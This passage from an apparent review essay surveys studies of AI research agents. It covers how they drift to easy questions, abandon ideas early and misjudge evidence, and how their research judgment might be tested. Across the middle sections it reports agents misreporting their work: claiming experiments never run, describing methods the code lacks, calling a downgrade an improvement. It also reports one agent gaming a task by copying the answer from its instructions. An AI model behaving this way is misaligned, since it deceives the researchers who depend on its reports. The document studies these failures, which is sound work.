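Du and Chung expected agents without a score to drift toward easy questions, so they added two features to Station. One is a Supervisor, an agent that may no longer run experiments or publish. After a short period on its own, every other agent has to send the Supervisor a proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would find its direction meaningful. The agent then commits to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on progress every 10 or 20 ticks and refuses almost all requests to change course, even after negative results or bugs. Its instructions forbid it to suggest topics.

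The other device, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks and has it review its own work as an outside expert would. The prompt comes from a fixed set, with questions such as whether the agent has kept switching directions after a few failed experiments, or whether an expert would dismiss the work as trivial. GPT-5.5 writes every review, even for agents that run on other models, because Du and Chung had found GPT models more neutral about the value of research.

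With both devices removed, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was largest for findings that required the agents to use what they had found inside the game-playing agent to change its behaviour. Without the devices, agents tended to keep cataloguing what the network represented. Projects also became shorter, averaging 55.5 ticks instead of 67.0. In the full system, one agent had been analysing how the network keeps track of walls, which never move. After a reflection, it applied the same analysis to the boxes, whose movements the network has to plan.

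The test removed both devices at once, so it can't show which one helped. Du and Chung found that agents deepened or validated their existing direction after 71.7% of reflections, but they give no figure for agents that hadn't reflected. Even without the devices, Station recovered about three times as many of the planning claims as the best comparison system, so most of its advantage comes from something else.

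### Choosing the easy question

Station's agents did best on the first steps of each problem. On language-model outputs, they recovered every claim that the outputs have a structure, but only 18.5% of the claims about how it could be used. On planning, they missed the finding that the network plans forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time.

The recurrent networks show how agents can neglect a question in favor of something easier to measure. The original paper explained how these networks hold information and then forget it, but Station's agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, because they could track their progress with a memory score. They recovered 7.4% of the claims about the abrupt forgetting in one type of network. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect. They note that work on memory performance has some scientific value, which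 made it harder for the added devices to discourage.

They also asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's own findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details and that resolving these would do little to answer the main question. This single rater had already answered the question in another way and may have judged alternatives harshly, but the complaint matches what the agents left undone.

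Agents with more freedom made even more convenient choices. In a development run for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an agent with no assigned area listed two candidates, picked an exact calculation for a classic probability problem, and finished in about 12 minutes of a three-hour limit. In a later run, the instructions assigned computer science and limited storage and computing. Seven of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, topics apparently drawn from its own working conditions. After the instructions dropped computer science and added a hint about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about society. Other parts of the setup also changed between these runs, but the shift suggests that a sentence or two from a person can largely determine the topics an agent considers.

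The five final runs chose among societal problems, but they all listed the same promising technology, AlphaEarth, and four of the five studies used it. AlphaEarth is a public collection of compact numerical summaries of satellite images. The instructions encouraged this convergence by requiring a recent technology and public data for checking the answers. AI reviewers from two companies scored the papers' novelty at 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. Gusev and Bernal Neira would not count the limited novelty heavily against the papers, because much published research applies a known technique to a new problem. They also cite an analysis of almost 18 million papers in which the most cited work combined conventional knowledge with one unusual pairing.

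An agent can also keep a hard question but switch to an easier method. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, ran four research projects with models from 2025. Three failed, and this kind of switch contributed to all three failures. One project was meant to combine a learned model of the world with a planner that searches through possible futures. After time limits stopped training at 1% of its planned steps, the coding agent rewrote the program around a simpler standard method and described the change as an improvement.

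The same habit appears in tasks that do have a score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks, drawn mostly from recent papers. Seventy tasks were open-ended and 30 had a target. One task with a target consisted of six estimation problems, scored by the average improvement over a reference solution. An agent scored −12.1 on one problem and correctly identified it as the main thing holding back its average. It tried once to fix that problem and failed, then spent the rest of its effort raising its score on another problem, where it already beat the reference, from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average from −2.03 to −1.96. Halving the shortfall on the first problem would have raised it by about 1.0.

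### Giving up early

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes "shadow evaluations", in which each agent worked on the central question of a paper that had not yet been published, so it could not find the answer online. That paper's authors, who had spent months on the problem, wrote the question without hinting at promising approaches. They later graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a top conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

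One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data. The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6.

The agents' opening ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents went wrong after that. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. After five hours, it had some promising results from the first and dropped the other two. The researchers had barred writing the paper in the first 48 hours but let a helper agent waive the rule. The other agent rejected all six approaches it tried within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called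 that conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and failing such a weak test is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose clearer invoices would reduce the share of customers who write to a help desk from 30% to 20%. If a help-desk agent compares two groups of 20 customers, a standard statistical test would detect this difference only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 290 customers in each group. An agent that stops after the small test will usually discard a good idea, and may wrongly report that clearer invoices make no difference.

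The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so those were rejected first. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" with each rejection. Once each agent had settled on a weak idea, it made the opposite mistake and never changed its basic approach, although it could have started helper agents with no memory of the failed work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

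A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses. It did find a real dataset, but its tests were again too small to settle anything, and it contributed nothing new.

These results come from two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also required each agent to produce a paper, so an agent could not report that it had no answer. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, and they say this could have influenced the design. They recruited collaborators with other views, some of whom attribute the failures to agents sticking to an early belief rather than to a lack of creativity.

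Commitment rules like Station's would have prevented the early exits, though they might also have kept an agent working on a dead end for longer. Du and Chung didn't measure that effect. Their scores aren't comparable with the shadow grades, because a report can recover many known findings and still not be publishable.

Agents can also stop exploring because something worked. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) calls this exploration collapse. In one case, an agent found within an hour that a particular activation function (a small formula inside a neural network) helped. In such runs, the agent often spent the remaining time adjusting random seeds and learning rates around that choice. People in the gem-searching experiment behaved similarly after they learned of a middling find.

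### Misjudging evidence

Fei and colleagues had a second agent read the code, logs and data from all 800 runs and label the failures, using 45 patterns that human experts had identified from complete runs. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. The most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent discovered a critical flaw while reviewing its own work but reported its conclusion unrevised. In 72.1% of runs, the report described a method that the code did not implement. The labelling agent agreed well with experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in its labels for judgment failures, including the one behind the 82.5% figure.

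The agents in the shadow evaluations also received warnings from a reviewing agent that each could consult. Across fifteen rounds, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised most of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight.

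Some agents also misjudge what is new. *Automating ML for Science* reports that Claude Code repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, a long-established way of reducing the step size during training, as a creative breakthrough. Trehan and Chopra saw a system keep testing its hypothesis after the method it was supposed to beat had scored 95% below its published level, which made any comparison meaningless.

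Accounts of the agents' honesty differ. The shadow evaluators found no attempt to misrepresent results in the final papers, and were surprised that agents dropped attractive claims in favour of negative ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found much worse behaviour. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. One difference is that the shadow agents had explicit instructions to double-check their helpers' reports, and caught five false or invented results by doing so.

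Human researchers also misjudge evidence. In another Station task, agents studied subliminal learning, in which one language model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, by training another on unrelated number sequences. The agents found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate setting of how much of the second model training could change. Human researchers reported the same pattern at about the same time, but later work found that it disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned for each setting.

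### A loop built to resist drift

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* that their earlier experiment loop kept making small refinements to whichever design was currently winning. The loop worked on a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles, and it scored designs by the robot's success rate, with extra weight on crowded rooms. In the new version, an agent must fill in an experiment card before each experiment with its prediction and the result that would refute it, and it can't edit either afterwards.

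The new loop also has kkanbu, a program that stores one researcher's preferences about research and answers questions based on them. Agents consult it about what to read, what to try, how to analyse a result and where to go next. To test kkanbu's effect, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop twice on the same eleven lines of research, once with it and once without.

Both versions refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses and recorded them as refuted. In the version without kkanbu, one experiment raised the score by 2.6 points, but the loop logged it as a failure because the prediction on its card was at least 3. The same version produced the best trained robot, with a score of 90.96, after two failures. Analysis of those failures showed that the expert program the robot was learning from never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments, so the agents added sidestepping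 to the expert and retrained the robot.

The version with kkanbu tried a wider range of approaches. Five of its experiments changed the robot's behaviour at the moment of use, without further training, while none of the other version's 34 did. One of the five added a filter that limits the robot's speed toward an obstacle. It raised a finished robot's score from 87.54 to 92.43, although the agents chose the filter's setting using the same rooms they used for scoring. Lessons also spread faster with kkanbu. Without it, agents on about seven lines of research each worked out the problem with the expert program before one of them acted on it. Yet kkanbu's hypotheses were right no more often than the other version's, and its numerical predictions were usually wrong.

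Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cards and strict roles prevent drift, and that kkanbu determines where the loop searches. The evidence about kkanbu comes from a comparison in which a different researcher operated each version. The evidence that the cards and roles prevent drift is weaker, because both versions had the cards and only the earlier loop drifted. Both versions also worked from instructions that already reflected much of the researcher's taste, including the emphasis on crowded rooms.

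### What practice could mend

**Misjudged evidence** looks like the easiest failure to reduce through training, because a program can check much of it. The files that contradict a report are usually in the agent's own working folder, so a verifier could compare the report with them and withhold reward when they disagree. Hidden tests, like those in Scientist World, would penalize conclusions that hold only on visible data. Some fixes need no training. For example, Fei and colleagues suggest rejecting a report until the agent has changed either the flawed result or the claim.

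An agent that loses reward for every flaw it notes and leaves unfixed could learn to stop noting flaws. Agents can also take shortcuts to raise their scores. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent was supposed to develop a method that learns to solve equations from examples. Instead, it found the exact solution in the instructions and submitted it without reading the training data.

**Giving up early** is harder to train away, though doing so is still plausible. Environments built from finished studies help because their builders know that at least one approach works. An agent that drops that approach after a weak test would get a worse result than one that tests it properly. The training would also need questions where the obvious approach fails, or the agent would learn never to quit.

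Station's runs averaged between 18 and 64 hours of experiments, depending on the question, so eight attempts at one question would take roughly 150 to 500 hours. AI reviews might provide a quicker reward, and the shadow evaluators saw some promise in them because the AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' drafts. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognized a good one, and a reviewer that rejects everything would be no use as a reward.

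Practice on scored tasks seems least likely to cure a preference for easy questions and might even strengthen it, since Station's agents turned to memory performance because it had a numerical measure. Two of the shadow evaluators, writing in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, mention more targeted training as a possible way for agents to overcome their lack of judgment, but they haven't tried it. For this failure, the training signal would have to come from people who can judge that a sound project isn't worth doing. Du and Chung collected a little of this signal, 24 ratings from one author on one question.

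## Testing whether practice has improved research judgment

The agents that dropped ideas early or drifted toward easy questions had never practised on tasks they proposed themselves. To find out whether such practice would improve their judgment, researchers need a test that separates judgment from the other abilities that training improves.

### What a higher score can hide

Suppose the help-desk agent spends a month on tasks it made up, and its score on an outside set of research tasks rises from 40 to 50. It may now choose better ideas, but its code may also crash less often, it may keep working for longer, or it may have learned how to lay out files for this kind of task.

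Much of the gain from ML-AutoResearch's generated tasks came from valid submissions, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with one benchmark's format may also have contributed. They doubt that this familiarity explains the whole gain, because their models also improved on two benchmarks with different formats.

Persistence can raise an agent's score even if its research judgment hasn't improved. *How Is Automated Research Evaluized?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an early result from MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview reached a medal score in 16.9% of single attempts, but with eight attempts at each competition, it reached one at least once in 34.1% of competitions. An agent that had learned only to keep trying would therefore look about twice as good when allowed eight attempts.

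Rating ideas on paper avoids the coding but doesn't show whether the ideas work. In one benchmark in the survey, ratings of how novel a method looked had a rank correlation of −0.06 with the method's performance. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes two blind studies by Si and colleagues that evaluated ideas first on paper and then through experiments. Reviewers first gave AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and researchers' ideas 4.84, although the AI system had picked its ideas from about 4,000 per topic and each researcher had written only one. Researchers then spent roughly 100 hours on each of 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and 58 reviewers judged the results. The AI ideas' advantage disappeared, as Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste*.

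### Judgment with the coding held fixed

One solution is to have the same model carry out all the ideas, as *Scientist World* did for its small idea-writing model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this design to whole series of experiments. The model under test describes each experiment in words and interprets the result, while Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs all the code. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences, and each allows 40 hours on one data-centre GPU. Twenty-four researchers attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each.

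The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human attempt needed 20 GPU-hours to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so the best model now chooses experiments more efficiently than the experts did.

However, every task came with a goal and a clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The models responded by building their own test sets, and the older model's sets often predicted the real score poorly. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model look for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The researchers' own submissions had none either.

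Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, isolated a smaller decision. Their research agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step but could run only one. When it picked at random, its average score on 20 machine-learning tasks was 0.684, where 1 equals the best published result. The score rose to 0.711 when a copy of the same model picked, and to 0.729 when that copy could first run small pilot experiments. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best on validation data, without counting the extra computing against the agent's computing budget, gave 0.748. By this standard, better picking could add at most about 0.064, and the model with pilot experiments achieved 70% of that gain.

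Kanke's study comes closest to testing how well models choose research questions. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with no suggestion of what to investigate. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Two other agents shared the implementation of all the experiments, including those ranked last. Including the low-ranked experiments matters because most records of research contain only the options that somebody chose.

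Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the top choice beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15.

The agents tended to write their obvious experiments first and rank experiments in roughly the order they wrote them. Their first choices passed their own thresholds more often than their last choices did, 47% against 29%. Agents that prefer predictable experiments would show this pattern, and a curriculum that rewards success could strengthen the preference. However, the auditors also favoured experiments that passed, and no person checked their verdicts.

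### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of the proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

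Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues read the discussion transcripts to find out why. In 17% of cases somebody had misread a proposal, in 23% the two researchers expected different experimental results, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. To get labels people would agree on, the team kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

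The correct answer to each pair is that researcher's preference. Comparing it with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion gave an estimated human accuracy of 77%. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model, at 60%, up from 48% when it reasoned only briefly. No other model clearly beat chance.

Part of Fable 5's shortfall came from the test format. Models saw the question behind a proposal and favoured the proposal that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A model could therefore improve on this test by losing this habit, without getting better at judging which research matters.

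A more basic weakness is that nobody ran any of the projects, so the test measures whether a model agrees with researchers, not whether the researchers were right. The filter also removed the close calls, which are the hard part of choosing a project. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on these pairs, but in *TasteVal* its normal multiplier was 1.12, about level with the best human attempts, on the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn tested it with and without a visible score. Despite the test's weaknesses, this contrast suggests that a model can be good at choosing the next experiment without being good at recognizing which proposal experts would fund.

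### How many comparisons a test needs

With a true accuracy of p and n independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.60 and n = 92, the standard error is about 0.051, so the 95% margin is plus or minus 10 points (1.96 standard errors). Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 70%, which is close to the estimate for people. The real margin is somewhat wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

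Baig and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to check whether a training method has improved a model's judgment. Suppose that a month of self-made practice raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, with separate sets of pairs for the two models, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

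or roughly 1,500 pairs for each model. With 92 pairs each, the test would detect the gain only about one time in ten. A ten-point gain would need about 350 pairs for each model.

Testing both models on the same pairs greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. If training corrects the model's answer on 12.5% of pairs and makes it wrong on another 7.5%, the gain is still five points, but about 630 pairs are enough to detect it.

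Labels of this kind take a lot of expert time. For every five questions, each of four researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion. That comes to 90 person-hours for the 45 questions, or about an hour for each pair that passed the filter. At that rate, labeling 1,500 pairs would take one expert most of a working year.

### Comparing agents with what researchers did next

Published papers provide far more answers without anyone labelling them. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had agents built on six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from it. They then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas in 2026.

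A language model summarized each idea in separate parts, such as its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another checked which parts agreed. Zhong and colleagues defined the human level as how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the agents reached 26% of that level on the literature they cited and 18% on their ideas. They still fell short of the human level when they wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

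Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the directions a community works on but not the specific approaches it takes. Their separate results for problems and approaches support this only weakly. In machine-learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, and 4% shared an approach. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered the problems of less than 2% of the papers and the approaches of about 0.2% at most. Matching an approach is harder than matching a problem for people too, and the model fell far below the human level on both.

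This test treats what researchers did as the correct answer, so a good question that nobody took up, such as bacterial sex in 1940, gets no credit. To check whether the unmatched proposals were neglected opportunities, eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them 2026 papers and half proposals, without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals that matched a paper scored 15 points below the papers, and unmatched proposals scored 26 points below.

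So the unmatched ideas were weaker on average. But the reviewers guessed that AI had written 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers, so they often knew which kind they were rating. Matching is also a poor guide to quality across models. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings, so a curriculum that rewarded agents for matching researchers might make their ideas worse.

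Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested a smaller decision, the choice of the next step in a single project. They gave eight models the goals and results of 19 machine-learning papers, along with pairs of possible next steps. One step in each pair was recommended by the paper's own authors, and the other came from a similar paper. As in the citation judge's test, a choice counted only if it held in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The models chose the recommended step in 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. In a pilot with ten people, 61% of choices were for the recommended step, but each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%.

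A rule of picking the step closer in meaning to the paper's own goals and results would have scored 80%, higher than any of the models, without using any judgment. Training could easily teach a model this rule. The authors' recommendation also isn't necessarily the best next step. In one pair, the developers of an efficient way to adapt language models wanted to build it into existing software, while GPT-5.2 Pro picked testing whether the method generalized. Trehan and Chopra therefore describe such choices as disagreements, not errors.

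### Predicting which idea will win

Benchmark results provide firmer answers than preferences do. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, which rank methods by score. The model reads a goal and descriptions of two methods, without their results, and predicts which method scored higher. Again, a prediction counts only if it is right whichever method is listed first.

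Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. These test pairs came from language processing, like the training pairs. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech and chemistry, the trained model scored 45.7%, up from at most 13% before training, but it no longer outperformed GPT-5, which scored 46.0%. On a test set that other researchers had built, a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5%.

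This is good evidence that training can improve a model's judgment of methods. However, newer methods usually win on leaderboards, and on the easiest pairs most of the trained models leaned toward newer ideas. One version began justifying its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. The correct answers also depend on the benchmark being worth winning, because both ideas in a pair always serve a goal that somebody else chose.

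Like the judges trained on citations, these models learned from records of human research. Whether practice on self-made tasks can teach the same thing remains to be tested.

### A test of a self-made curriculum

A direct test would train copies of one model in three groups. The first group practises on tasks that its models propose and select themselves. The second gets tasks drawn at random from an untrained copy's proposals, after they pass the same validity check as the first group's. The third gets tasks chosen by people. An untrained copy serves as the baseline.

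Every group needs the same total compute, including the compute used to write, check and discard tasks. Otherwise the group training on self-chosen tasks would get more compute as well as different tasks, as happened in part of *CompassPlay*'s comparison. Each group also needs several training runs. With only one run per group, even 1,500 comparisons could show only that one trained model is better than another, and the difference might be due to chance in a single run.

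The test should use fields and task formats that no group has practised on. It has two halves:

1. For method choice, each model receives questions in an unfamiliar field and proposes one approach to each. A fixed model implements all the approaches with the same budget, and hidden tests score them. The implementer also tries ideas of its own, the comparison missing from *Scientist World*.
2. For problem choice, each model receives a field and its data but no question. At the help desk, it might get the messages, the invoices and the staffing records, with an instruction to find out something worth knowing. It proposes five studies and ranks them, and the fixed implementer carries out all five.

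All models need identically worded instructions, because the wording easily steered the agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*.

An editor should first rewrite all the proposals in one style. Experts in the field then compare studies from different groups, without knowing which group produced them, and decide which was more worth doing. They should judge once from the proposals and again after seeing the results. In the first judgment they can't favour a dull study just because it worked, and in the second they can correct for a proposal that only sounded good.

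Expert errors increase the number of comparisons the test needs. Suppose that the self-chosen group really has the better study in 60% of comparisons, and that experts recognize the better study 77% of the time. The experts will then pick the group's study in 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.23, or 55.4%, of comparisons. Distinguishing this from an even split takes about 670 comparisons, compared with about 190 if the experts made no errors.

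If the group that chose its own tasks did better than the others only at choosing methods, its practice would have taught it to solve problems better but not which ones to pick. If it did no better than the random group at choosing methods or problems, letting the model choose its own tasks would have added nothing. Better problem choice in unfamiliar fields would be the strongest evidence that the agent had gained judgment.

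Researchers have already tried most of the pieces separately.

| Part of the test | Closest work so far | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-made against human-made practice | Zhao and colleagues, and Sundaram and colleagues, in code and mathematics | Research tasks |
| One fixed implementer | *Scientist World*; Jaffe and Sherburn | Questions chosen by the models |
| Agents choose the question, and every proposal runs | Kanke | Human judges, and agents trained on self-made tasks |
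| Experts rate ideas blind | Zhong and colleagues | Results from carrying out the proposals |
| Experts judge finished research | The shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | Blind judging, and questions chosen by the agents |

No published study appears to have trained research agents on tasks they made themselves and then had experts do a blind review of the new problems those agents chose.
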